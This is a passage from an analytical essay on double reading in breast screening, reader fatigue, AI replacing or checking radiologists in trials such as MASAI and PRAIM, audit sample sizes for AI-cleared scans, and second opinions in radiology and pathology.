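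Suppose first readers recall 100 women at their first screens. Second readers who can't see the decisions disagree about 30 of the women, who then go to arbitration. Second readers who can see the decisions disagree about only 25, so five more women go straight to further tests, although an arbitrator might have cleared them. Agreeing with a recall removes the third opinion, even though it can feel like the cautious choice.

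If we treat the first reader's decisions as the work to be checked, we can also use the published counts to roughly estimate the second readers' catch rates. For false alarms, the catch rate is the share of healthy women flagged by the first reader whom the second reader did not flag. For missed cancers, it is the number of cancers that only the second reader found, divided by that number plus the number of cancers that appeared within three years in women who were not recalled.

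| | Decision hidden | Decision visible |
|---|---|---|
| First reader's false alarms caught | 45% | 38% |
| First reader's missed cancers caught | 29% | 30% |
| Women recalled after arbitration | 3.96% | 4.16% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 22.1% | 20.6% |
| Sensitivity of the whole process | 82.4% | 82.6% |

The catch rates for missed cancers are probably too low, because some of the cancers found later were absent or not yet visible at screening. This makes it hard to tell whether second readers are really better at catching false alarms than misses, as the argument about findings and absences predicts. The comparison between the two columns is more useful, and it shows that second readers who could see the first decision caught fewer false alarms than those who could not, and about the same share of missed cancers.

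Other differences between the centres could explain part of this. First readers also recalled fewer women where the second reader worked blinded (5.09% against 5.35%), even though they decide first and so have no decision to copy. This gap is larger than the gap in final recalls. Cooper and colleagues suggest that centres using blinded reading may have had more experienced readers or different patients. First readers may also behave differently when they know a colleague will see their decision.

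At six centres that used both blinded and unblinded reading, the odds of recall were still about 12% lower with blinded reading. Differences between centres are therefore a less likely explanation, but other explanations remain possible because the first reader chose whether to hide their decision.

The evidence for copying is stronger than the evidence that blinding reduces recalls. Among women whom the first reader had cleared, second readers recalled the same share at blinded centres as at unblinded ones. If readers at the blinded centres were simply more reluctant to recall anyone, that share should have been lower there.

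A Dutch study by Klompenhouwer and colleagues, which Cooper and colleagues discuss, found a different effect. The programme recalled every woman whom either reader flagged, without arbitration. Its sensitivity was 83.1% when the second reader could not see the first reader's decision and 75.5% when they could. Blinding also raised the recall rate from 2.9% to 3.3%.

Under the Dutch rule, a second reader who copies a recall changes nothing, because the woman will be recalled anyway. So if seeing the first reader's decision reduced sensitivity, it must have made second readers less willing to overrule an all-clear, a kind of copying that did not show up in England. But the Dutch study found no clear difference in the number of cancers detected at screening. The two groups differed in the number of interval cancers that followed, so something other than the readers' behaviour may have contributed.

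The Dutch researchers also had a third reader review the disagreements and decide which women to recall. With those decisions, sensitivity would have been 76.0% with blinding and 72.7% without, and recall rates would have been almost equal, at 2.2% and 2.3%. In that exercise, arbitration removed false alarms but also most of the sensitivity that blinding had seemed to add. The effect of showing a checker the first answer therefore depends partly on how disagreements are resolved.

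### Do readers stop noticing cancers as they tire?

A common worry is that human checkers get tired and stop noticing errors. Psychologists call this decline in detection during a monitoring task a vigilance decrement. During the Second World War, radar operators began to miss aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth then asked Royal Air Force observers to watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour, and he recommended half-hour shifts. By 2024 the medical database Medline listed 608 studies of the effect, but Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found only four that had looked for it in people doing their real jobs.

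Laboratory studies gave some reason to worry that radiologists miss more as they read more images. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) reanalysed six of these studies. Readers' sensitivity to lung nodules fell by 41 percentage points over 100 CT scans and by 8 over 100 chest X-rays. Over 60 X-rays of possible fractures, sensitivity barely changed but specificity rose by 27 points. In the short sets of mammograms, sensitivity rose over the set of 27 and did not fall over the set of 50.

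Those tests were very different from screening. Between 41% and 76% of the cases were abnormal, and the readers knew that no patient depended on their answers. In the CT study, which showed by far the largest fall, the scans scrolled past at a fixed speed.

The CO-OPS trial tested a simple remedy for reader fatigue in real clinics. Two readers who go through a batch in the same order will both be tired when they reach the same women's mammograms. If the second reader starts from the other end, each woman gets at least one fairly fresh reader. Software randomly assigned batches, covering 1,194,147 women in total, to be read in the same order or in opposite orders. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues reported in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* that cancer detection rates were 0.88% with opposite orders and 0.87% with the same order. Recalls and disagreements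 hardly differed either.

The median batch held only 35 women's mammograms, so readers may have finished before they got tired. Many readers did several batches in a row, though, so for the 2024 study Taylor-Phillips and colleagues joined those batches together. They followed 360 readers through as many as 200 women without a break of 20 minutes or more. Reading 200 takes about two hours at the median pace. The analysis covered 1,069,566 women and used only first readers' decisions, so copying could not affect the results.

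| Point in the session | Women recalled | Average time per woman |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.66% | 73.7 seconds |
| 100th woman | 3.69% | 60.6 seconds |
| 200th woman | 3.24% | 55.1 seconds |

As readers worked through a batch, they got faster and recalled fewer women, and the researchers found no significant fall in cancer detection or sensitivity. Recalls fell in the same way whichever end of the batch a reader started from, so the drop can't be explained by suspicious cases coming first. The pattern also appeared among sessions of similar length, so it didn't arise because faster readers chose longer sessions.

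Most likely, readers change how suspicious a mammogram must look before they recall the woman. Imagine that a reader scores every mammogram for suspicion from 0 to 100 and recalls every woman who scores above 40. If the reader raises the threshold to 45, women who score between 40 and 45 are no longer recalled. When that group includes many healthy women and almost none with cancer, the reader's decisions become more accurate even though the reader is no better at seeing cancer. The English data fit this explanation, because readers' ability to tell cancers from healthy tissue stayed about the same while their threshold rose. Breaks partly reset the threshold. Readers recalled about 5% of women at the start of the working day and 4.7% after shorter breaks, and the rate fell again each time.

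The finding on missed cancers is less certain than the one on recalls. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues estimate that the odds of detecting a cancer are multiplied by 0.998 for every five women whose mammograms are read. Over 200 women, this compounds to a fall in the odds of about 8%, with a margin of error from a 21% fall to a 3% rise. The data are consistent with no loss, but also with a loss that would matter in a national programme.

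Norwegian data suggest a loss of about the same size. *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance* (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) analysed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists. Between the 10th and the 200th woman in a session, the cancers radiologists flagged fell from 4.0 to 3.6 per 1,000 readings, while false alarms fell from 5.4% to 3.9%. Radiologists sent around 40 fewer healthy women for discussion for each cancer they no longer flagged. They also read faster as the session went on, but the researchers attribute only 17% of the fall in flagged cancers to this.

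The Norwegian figures also have weaknesses. They leave out interval cancers, so a cancer counts as missed only if the other reader found it. Radiologists also seem to have read some suspicious cases first. The first three women in a session were almost twice as likely as women after the 66th to have a cancer that the reader flagged. The researchers left those three out of their main analysis, but some sorting may have remained. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest another reason why Norway might lose more cancers than England. If English readers start with a lower threshold for recall, the cases they stop recalling will contain fewer cancers.

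These readers keep their ability to see cancers after half an hour, contrary to what the radar studies would suggest, but they become less willing to raise an alarm. That helps if they were raising too many alarms, but does harm if many real errors look only mildly suspicious. A person checking AI output could change in the same way, and anyone who measured only speed and false alarms would see an improvement.

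Mammogram readers also have advantages that other checkers may lack. They set their own pace, take breaks when they like, and can look at each image until they decide. They also get feedback on their performance. *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice*, the NHS guidance for screening staff, calls for yearly appraisals that cover each reader's recall and cancer detection rates, and for readers to review interval cancers. An employer could give the same advantages to someone reviewing a finished AI report. Someone watching an AI agent act in real time has a job closer to a radar watch, where a missed signal may be gone before the operator can look again.

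## AI takes the place of a human reader in screening

Before researchers tried replacing one of the two readers with AI, screening software only assisted radiologists. Computer-aided detection (CAD), on sale since the early 2000s, marked suspicious spots on a mammogram for the radiologist to inspect. American insurers widely paid for it, but large studies found that it didn't make radiologists more accurate. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes one of these studies, which Fenton and colleagues published in 2007. After clinics adopted CAD, radiologists found 34% more in situ cancers, though that rise could have been chance. They didn't find more invasive cancers, and CAD led to more false alarms. In 2015, Lehman and colleagues also found no gain in accuracy.

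CAD added checking without removing any reading, because radiologists had to dismiss the false marks and still search the whole image.

Newer systems learn from large collections of past mammograms and give each whole examination a score for how suspicious it looks. A screening programme can use that score to decide how many human readers should examine the images.

### One reader for most women

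MASAI, a Swedish trial, was the first randomized test of this idea. Between April 2021 and December 2022, software at four screening sites randomly assigned 105,934 women to either ordinary double reading or reading supported by an AI system called Transpara. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

Radiologists could see the score as they read. For scores of 8 and above, the software could also mark suspicious areas, but radiologists were supposed to turn on the marks only after reading the images. For roughly the most suspicious 1% of examinations, they were told to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

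*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the readings and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues), published in The Lancet in January 2026, added the final results.

| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
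| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group needed 44% fewer readings because most mammograms no longer had a second reader. Only the 3,800 examinations that scored 10 and the 368 that got no score went to two readers. That made about 4,200 second readings, compared with about 52,900 in the other group, a difference of about 48,700. The total difference was slightly smaller, at 48,444, because the AI group was slightly larger and had a few more meetings to settle doubtful cases. A radiologist still read every mammogram, so a programme that works this way can't cut its readings by much more than half.

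Lång and colleagues did not time those readings. They estimated the time saved among the first 80,000 women by assuming that a radiologist reads 50 examinations an hour, which gave 4.6 months of one radiologist's work. The true saving could be smaller if looking at the AI's marks slows radiologists down, or larger if a low score speeds them up.

The AI saved work by showing where a second reading was most likely to be useful. Among the first 40,000 or so women in the AI group, the cancers were very unevenly spread:

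| AI score | Women | Cancers found | Women per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |

Dropping second readings can't by itself find more cancers, so the 29% rise in the detection rate presumably came from the scores and marks. Lång and colleagues wanted the scores to make radiologists less inclined to raise false alarms on low-scoring examinations and more alert on high-scoring ones. The radiologists still used their own judgment, recalling only 38.9% of the women in the most suspicious group. We can't tell from the trial how much of the gain came from the marks and how much from knowing the score.

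### What happened to interval cancers

Finding more cancers helps women only if some of those cancers would have harmed them. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which are cancers found after a clear screen. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other group, a 12% reduction according to the Lancet's press text, carried in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

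The trial doesn't establish a reduction in interval cancers. The ratio between the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that the new method was not worse by more than a chosen margin, in this case 20%. The top of the interval, 18%, falls just inside that margin. A clinic like those in the trial can therefore drop most second readings without much risk of a large rise in interval cancers, which is useful for a programme short of radiologists. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, supports the use of AI in screening but notes that the 12% difference was not statistically significant.

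The rise in sensitivity, from 73.8% to 80.5%, is less likely to be chance, but it is not straightforward to interpret. The researchers calculated sensitivity by dividing the cancers found at screening by those cancers plus the interval cancers, which gives 338 out of 420 in the AI group and 262 out of 355 in the other. Random assignment should have put about the same number of women with cancer in each group, yet the AI group had 65 more diagnoses. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screen. Others might never have caused harm, but finding them raises measured sensitivity as much as finding deadly cancers does.

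If all 76 extra cancers found at screening had been about to appear as interval cancers, the AI group would have had about 17 interval cancers instead of 82. So most of them would not have appeared within two years, and a second reader would not have been blamed for missing them. Their characteristics are somewhat reassuring. Hernström and colleagues report that 53 of the 76 were invasive, that most of the extra invasive cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes, and that the AI group had no more of the lowest-grade ductal carcinomas in situ. If the AI is finding dangerous cancers early, fewer advanced cancers should appear in the next screening round.

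All the readings took place at one Swedish unit, with 16 mostly experienced radiologists, one AI system and one make of mammography machine. ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish trial, tested a simpler arrangement in which AI replaced one of the two radiologists on every examination. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, reports that one radiologist with AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09), while AI alone found 0.98 times as many (0.93 to 1.04). The review pooled ScreenTrustCAD with MASAI and a Korean study but advised against using the pooled figure, because the three studies were designed to answer different questions.

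### An AI that checks the radiologist

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a German study of 461,818 women at 12 sites in which the AI mostly checked radiologists' work. Two radiologists read every examination, and each could choose to use viewing software with an AI made by Vara, a Berlin company. The AI tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal. If a radiologist cleared an examination that the AI had rated highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert appeared and pointed to the spot, and the radiologist could then change the decision or keep it.

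With AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. Those figures depend on a statistical adjustment, because radiologists chose case by case whether to use the AI software. Some used it for examinations tagged normal and switched to their usual software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the comparison group. Before adjustment, the rates were 6.4 and 6.0. Eisemann and colleagues got similar results with several other adjustment methods, but a randomised trial like MASAI is stronger evidence. Vara also funded the study, according to MedTech Dive.

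Radiologists saw 2,233 safety-net alerts and changed their minds after 1,077 of them, and 204 of those women turned out to have cancer. That is one cancer for every 11 alerts, whereas English second readers had to read 1,284 women's mammograms to find one extra cancer. Each alert gives the radiologist just one place to check. Even if each took two minutes to consider, the radiologists spent only about 22 minutes per cancer, compared with about 25 hours in England.

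The comparison slightly favors the AI. Eisemann and colleagues say that these 204 cancers would otherwise have gone undetected, but in some cases the other radiologist may also have flagged the woman. No one knows yet how many cancers are among the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected.

When the AI tagged an examination "normal", radiologists had to check its claim that there was nothing to find. They spent a median of 16 seconds on these examinations, compared with 30 seconds on examinations with neither a tag nor an alert. Some of that difference would exist without AI, because clear images are quicker to read. The researchers also couldn't time the comparison group.

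The tags may also have affected what radiologists found. Among examinations that the AI classified as normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 women (1.3 per 10,000) when at least one radiologist used the AI software, and 25 in 107,164 women (2.3 per 10,000) when neither did. Trusting the tag too much could produce such a gap, but radiologists in the AI group recalled slightly more of these women (1.2% against 1.1%), which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The numbers are also small, and the women were not randomly assigned.

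### What the saved readings are worth

MASAI's cost-effectiveness analysis was still under way when Hernström and colleagues published. Barcelona radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) that the final results didn't include a cost-effectiveness analysis either.

The trial's counts allow a rough calculation of how much a programme could pay for the AI. Double reading took 2.07 readings per woman, including those at meetings, and reading with AI took 1.15, a saving of 0.92. That saving is worth £5.43 or £23.10 per woman at the two British estimates of what a reading costs, £5.90 and £25.11. If the AI costs more than that, it is worth the extra only if it improves women's health or reduces the cost of treating them. The extra cancers make that hard to judge, because treating a cancer early can save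 money but treating a harmless one wastes it.

Counting readings may also overstate the time saved. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's AI on 115,973 past mammograms from five English screening services. In a simulation, replacing the second reader with the AI cut reading time by 32%, not by half. Arbitrating disagreements between the AI and the first reader probably accounts for much of the difference.

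### Scans that nobody reads

To save much more than half of the readings, a programme has to let some scans go unread. PRAIM's results give a good idea of the effect. If no radiologist had looked at the 262,055 examinations that the AI tagged as normal, the programme would have missed 45 of the 2,881 cancers it found, or 1.6%, and avoided 3,067 recalls. Finding each of those 45 cancers took about 11,600 readings and 68 recalls. At PRAIM's average of 39 seconds for an examination tagged normal, that is about 126 hours of reading per cancer, five times as long as second reading takes to find a cancer in England.

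Eisemann and colleagues simulated this arrangement and found that detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, because the safety net led to far more detections than would have been lost by leaving scans unread. The count of 45 includes only cancers that a radiologist saw. Cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed would appear later, but reading the scans hadn't caught those either.

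A programme can clear more or fewer scans by moving the threshold. In the studies that *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* reviewed, the AI removed between 20% and 70% of examinations. In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) used 114,229 mammograms to develop a method for choosing the threshold by weighing the caseload removed against the cancers missed.

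AI can replace the human reader for a smaller share of chest X-rays in hospitals, because many more of the patients are ill. In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues tested a commercial AI on X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. Three specialists had judged 429 of the X-rays normal. The AI was set to clear an X-ray only when its confidence was high, and it correctly cleared 120 of the 429. That would have reduced the number of X-rays left for human readers by 7.8%.

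The AI recognised 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays as abnormal, compared with only 72.3% for the hospitals' own radiology reports. But of the 130 X-rays that the AI cleared, 10 were abnormal, or one in 13. The specialists counted minor findings as abnormal, and only one of the 10 misses was critical. Even so, a doctor who receives a report from such a system wants to know how often a cleared X-ray is really clear, and the 99.1% sensitivity doesn't measure that.

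Plesner's group then ran a second study that ignored findings with no clinical importance. AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?* reports the results at three settings:

| Important findings missed | Unremarkable X-rays cleared |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 24.5% |
| 1% | 47.1% |
| 2% | 52.7% |

Raising the AI's miss rate from 0.1% to 1% nearly doubles the number of X-rays that nobody has to read, but raising it to 2% adds only a few more. Radiologists' reports missed 12.8% of the important findings, far more than the AI did at any of these settings. But when the researchers set the AI to miss about as many as the radiologists did, more of its misses were critical than theirs, so comparing an AI with a person requires considering how serious the misses are as well as how many there are.

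Requiring a person to read every X-ray can also delay reports. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* argues for letting AI report clear X-rays in Britain, and cites an estimate that 330,000 X-rays there had been waiting more than 30 days for a report. Without AI, those patients wait over a month for a radiologist's report. Under the paper's proposal, the doctor who ordered the X-ray could still ask a radiologist to look at it.

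### Rules in Europe and the United States

European regulators already allow AI to report some scans alone. In 2022, ChestLink, an AI from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, became the first fully autonomous imaging product with a CE mark, which medical devices need for sale in the European Union (MedImaging International, *First Autonomous AI Medical Imaging Application Reads Chest X-Rays without Radiologist Involvement*, 2022). Plesner and colleagues tested ChestLink in their first study (Morton, *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows*, 2023).

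Vara received the first such certification for mammograms in September 2026. Its AI may report examinations it classifies as clearly normal without a radiologist, but at least one radiologist must read each of the others. The certificate covers organised screening but not women with symptoms. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* notes that the company cites PRAIM as its main evidence, although radiologists in PRAIM read every scan. The simulation is relevant, but no published trial of comparable size has left the scans that AI classifies as clearly normal unread and followed the women afterwards.

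Certification allows a programme to use the system but doesn't oblige it to, and national screening guidelines still determine whether it does. Vara doesn't expect programmes to adopt it straight away. The EU's AI Act will also require human oversight of high-risk medical AI, though not until 2 August 2028, according to The Next Web. Vara argues that its monitoring software meets this requirement. The software tracks each site's equipment, recall rate and cancer detection rate, and returns the site to full human reading if these move outside set limits. On that interpretation, people can meet the requirement by overseeing the system as a whole, without looking at each scan.

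The United States is more cautious about radiology, though it doesn't rule out autonomous AI in medicine. In 2018 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR to diagnose diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina without a clinician interpreting them. The main American radiology societies later urged the agency in a letter not to allow autonomous AI in their field yet, saying the necessary level of safety was "a long way off" (AuntMinnie, *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*). A newer product, Aidoc's First Read, drafts chest X-ray reports for a radiologist to approve. The FDA has given it a designation meant for promising new devices (AuntMinnie, *FDA grants Aidoc Breakthrough Device Designation for chest x-ray AI*).

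In 2026 the FDA also refused to exempt certain radiology AI from review before sale. It did so partly because it is hard to tell when such software is wrong, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. A doctor often can't find out whether a patient has the disease until after the error has done harm. Even a careful look at a mammogram may not be enough, and the doctor then needs a biopsy.

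### How many scans to audit before trusting the rest

Before a screening programme stops having people read the scans that an AI clears, it should find out how often those scans contain a cancer. The obvious way is to have people read a random sample of them. If a fraction p of the cleared scans contain a cancer, the chance that a sample of n scans contains none is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, so a sample of that size with no cancers gives 95% confidence that the rate is below p. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, the sample would need about 3,000 scans. At the English average of 69 seconds per scan, one person could read them in about 58 hours.

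Missing a cancer in 1 of every 1,000 cleared scans is a weak standard for a disease as rare as breast cancer. PRAIM found about 6.2 cancers per 1,000 women. If an AI cleared 56.7% of the scans and missed a cancer in 1 of every 1,000 it cleared, it would miss 0.57 cancers per 1,000 women screened, or about 9% of the total. English programmes pay for a second reading of every mammogram to raise detection by about the same share.

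When a disease is rare, any AI that clears scans looks accurate. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* describes an emergency department where 4 of 346 chest X-rays showed a collapsed lung. The AI found three of the four, and it was right about 99.7% of the X-rays it marked as showing no collapsed lung. An AI that marked all 346 that way would have been right about 98.8% of them.

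A limit of 1 in 5,000 would hold the loss to about 2% of cancers, but the audit would need about 15,000 scans and 290 hours. The AI would also have to be much better than the limit to be likely to pass. In PRAIM, radiologists found a cancer in about 1 in 5,800 of the scans tagged normal. An AI with that miss rate meets the 1 in 5,000 limit, but a sample of 15,000 scans would contain two or three misses on average, and the chance of finding none is only about 8%. Even the easier audit of 3,000 scans would fail such an AI about 40% of the time. Auditors can allow for a few misses if they use a larger sample. Allowing one miss under the 1 in 1,000 limit raises the sample from 3,000 scans to about 4,700.

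These figures assume that auditors notice every cancer. If they notice 80%, the audit of 3,000 grows to about 3,750. Auditors may also miss more cancers than usual when they read thousands of scans that are almost all clear. A programme can instead wait for interval cancers to appear in the cancer registry, as MASAI did. This requires no extra reading, but it takes at least two years, and some of the cancers that appear will have been invisible at screening.

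One audit may not be valid everywhere or for long. A study described by the University of St. Gallen found that AI performance varied considerably between mammography machines, and recommended testing the AI on each one before use. When researchers connected Google's AI to 12 English sites, they found that its scores had shifted and had to reset the threshold. Companies also change their software. Vara updated the AI models three times during PRAIM's 20 months. A typical site screened about 40,000 women in that time, so each version would have cleared about 5,700 scans there on average. At that rate, the site could have completed the 3,000-scan audit for each version by reading about half of the scans it hoped to skip, but it would have had too few scans to complete the 15,000-scan audit.

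Programmes can reduce this work by sharing results between sites with the same machines, and by running each new version on old mammograms with known outcomes. Lång and colleagues plan to keep MASAI's images for that purpose. These tests take almost no radiologist time, because people have already read the images and the registry has recorded the cancers. But they won't reveal a problem with a new machine, so somebody still has to watch for changes once the AI is in use.

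Such a problem would be slow to show up in the cancer detection rate. A typical PRAIM site screened about 2,000 women a month and found about 12 cancers. If the AI's miss rate rose from 1 in 5,800 to 1 in 1,000, the site would find roughly one cancer fewer each month, and normal variation could hide that for years. Changes in the AI's scores might give an earlier warning, but only if the fault affects the scores. The site can measure misses directly only if radiologists keep reading some of the scans the AI clears.

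## Second opinions on scans and tissue samples

A screening programme looks for one disease in people who mostly don't have it, while hospital radiologists see patients with symptoms or injuries and look for anything that could explain them. Some hospitals have a second radiologist re-read some of these scans, and cancer centres often re-examine tissue samples that another hospital has diagnosed. Researchers who study these second opinions usually count discrepancies, meaning differences between the two readings, regardless of which is right.

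*Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* (Geijer and Geijer, 2018) covers 46 studies in which one radiologist re-read another's scans or X-rays. It excludes screening and the checking of trainees' work. The share of cases with a significant discrepancy ranged from 0.4% to 22%. The review gives no average because the definition of "significant" varied too much between studies.

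### Why the rates vary

Dividing 100 by the discrepancy rate gives the number of re-readings it takes to find one discrepancy. These are some of the studies in the review:

| What the second reader re-read | Important discrepancies | Re-readings per discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency head CT scans | 0.4% | 250 |
| Brain specialists' reports, re-read by a colleague | 2% | 50 |
| Random sample of CT, MRI and ultrasound | 2.7% | 37 |
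| Brain scans from other hospitals | 7.7% | 13 |
| Chest CT scans that the first reader chose | 9% | 11 |
| Brain scans sent for a specialist opinion | 13% | 8 |
| Abdominal CT scans that the first reader chose | 14% | 7 |
| Children's scans sent to a children's hospital | 22% | 5 |

Part of the spread comes from the type of case. Brain specialists who re-read 1,081 emergency head CTs found only four clinically significant errors. Error rates can be low for children's images too. A specialist who re-read 3,865 X-rays of children's arms and legs found mistakes in 2.7%. Discrepancies are more common when the patient is likely to be ill and the images are complicated. In a French study of 105 badly injured patients, the first reading of the whole-body CT missed 280 of 765 injuries, 31 of them major. These scans contain many images, and the first radiologist often reads them under stress.

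The second reader's training matters too. In one American study, radiologists reviewed reports on body CT scans that general radiologists had written outside normal hours. The hospital's main abdominal specialists found major discrepancies in 4.4% of the reports they reviewed, while colleagues who worked in that specialty only part of the time found them in 2.0%.

The third influence is how the cases were selected. In the Norwegian studies of chest and abdominal CT, the first radiologist decided which scans needed a second look and presumably picked the harder ones. Doctors also tend to refer a scan elsewhere because something about it puzzles them. The 22% rate comes from specialists re-reading referred cases, so we can't use it to estimate how much they would find in a children's hospital's routine work.

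### What each discrepancy costs

If re-reading a scan takes ten minutes, finding one important discrepancy takes about 42 hours among emergency head CTs, but less than an hour and a half among brain scans sent for a specialist opinion. A hospital with limited specialist hours will therefore find far more of these discrepancies by re-reading selected types of scan than by re-reading everything.

In Norwegian hospitals where a second radiologist re-read about a third of all examinations, re-reading took an estimated 20–25% of radiologists' working time. If they spent the rest of their time on first readings, a re-reading took 75% to 100% as long as an average first reading, which gives a rough estimate of V/C. Radiologists also do other work, which would push the ratio up, but they may have mainly re-read long cases such as CT scans, which would make the true ratio lower.

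Geijer and Geijer suggest re-reading only high-risk types of examination. They also suggest sending more scans to specialists for the first reading, since one reading by a specialist may be better value than two by generalists. A low discrepancy rate doesn't necessarily make re-reading poor value, though. English breast screening pays for 1,284 second readings to find one extra cancer, so 250 re-readings could be worthwhile if they uncover a dangerous bleed in the brain.

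In 1978, Hessel, Herman and Swensson had eight radiologists independently read the same 100 chest X-rays, then compared ways of combining their reports. The most effective method used two readers and, when they disagreed, a third who read the X-ray without knowing what they disagreed about. This method cut errors by 37% and increased correct interpretations by 18%, but raised the cost of each error-free interpretation by 19%.

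*Four Common X-Ray Procedures* (Wagner and Krieger, 1982), a background paper for the US Congress, reports that single readers interpreted 43.3% of the X-rays correctly. Systems with two readers did better but still interpreted only 50% to 54.7% correctly, depending on how they settled disagreements.

The 19% figure also understates the extra work for radiologists. If there are 18% more correct interpretations and each costs 19% more, total spending rises by about 40%. But the method needs at least twice as many readings, which would at least double spending if readings were the only cost, so the figure presumably also includes the cost of taking the X-ray. Each correct interpretation took at least 1.7 times as many readings as before (2 / 1.18).

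### When two readers disagree, who is right?

Many studies assume the second reader is right, so they count every discrepancy as a mistake by the first. Geijer and Geijer warn that this can inflate error rates, especially when the second reader is a specialist who decides what belongs in the report. A later test or operation is a better way to check who was right, and a few researchers have used one.

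These studies mostly support the specialists. For brain scans from other hospitals, the second opinion was more accurate in 84% of the cases that a later diagnosis could settle. For scans sent to the children's hospital, the figure was 90%.

Kuijpers, Visser and colleagues (2015), in *Improved cytodiagnostics and quality of patient care through double reading*, found the same in a Dutch group of pathology laboratories. The laboratories sent difficult or suspicious cases to two experts, who re-examined 218 samples of loose cells, such as fluid from around the lungs, without seeing the first pathologist's diagnosis. The experts' diagnosis differed from the first in 87 cases, and the difference was major in 28 (12.8% of all samples). Solid tissue later taken from the same place settled 22 of the disagreements, and the expert had been right in 21. In the other case, both readers had missed mesothelioma,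 a cancer of the lining around the lungs.

Even a good second reader sometimes replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Suppose a hospital always adopts the second opinion on brain scans from elsewhere, and 84% of the changes improve the report and 16% make it worse. Every 100 changes then produce a net gain of 68 better reports. The hospital needs about 13 re-readings to find one discrepancy, but about 19 to gain one net improvement. If the two readers were equally skilled, each would be right in about half of their disagreements, and always adopting the second reading would gain nothing. They would have to discuss the case or ask a third reader.

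Discrepancy rates can also understate errors, because two readers who make the same mistake agree. Suppose two radiologists each miss 20 of 100 tumours. If their misses are unrelated, they miss about 4 of the same tumours and disagree about 32. If they miss 15 of the same tumours, they disagree about only 10. The second pair would seem more reliable from disagreements alone, although together they miss almost four times as many tumours. The 2% rate among brain specialists could reflect excellent reading, but they all worked at the same institution and may have made some of the same mistakes.

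Discrepancy rates can also be lower because second readers copy the first, as seen among English mammogram readers. Geijer and Geijer cite an earlier review of CT that found major discrepancies in 2.4% of cases overall, and in fewer when the second reader knew what the first had reported. Seeing the first report might also have helped the second reader get the answer right.

Many real discrepancies make no difference to the patient. In a study of 512 CT scans of injured patients, the second reader disagreed with 30% of the reports, but doctors changed the patient's care in only 2.3% of cases. It took about three re-readings to find a disagreement and 43 to change anyone's care. In another study, of 143 cancer patients, second readings led to major disagreements about 17% of the scans and changed treatment for 3% of the patients.

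Whether a second opinion changes a patient's care depends on when it arrives. Radiology Business' *Emergency overreads change care for 92% of patients with discrepant outside reports* describes a hospital that re-read scans of emergency patients transferred from elsewhere. Doctors there may not have settled on a diagnosis yet, so a different reading is more likely to affect what they do.

The amount of checking needed to find one discrepancy can vary several-fold, depending on which discrepancies are counted. In *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call*, senior radiologists reviewed 993 CT and MRI reports that trainees had written overnight. They found one discrepancy of any kind for every 7 reports, one that changed the patient's care for every 18, and one major discrepancy for every 55.

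Later diagnoses are also an imperfect way to check the original reading, because they introduce hindsight. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* cites a study of old mammograms from women who were later diagnosed with breast cancer. Reviewers who didn't know about the diagnosis saw signs of cancer in 41% of the mammograms, while reviewers who knew what doctors later found saw signs in 75%. The original reader didn't know where to look, so it would be unfair to count all of the extra cases as errors.

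### Where pathologists draw the line

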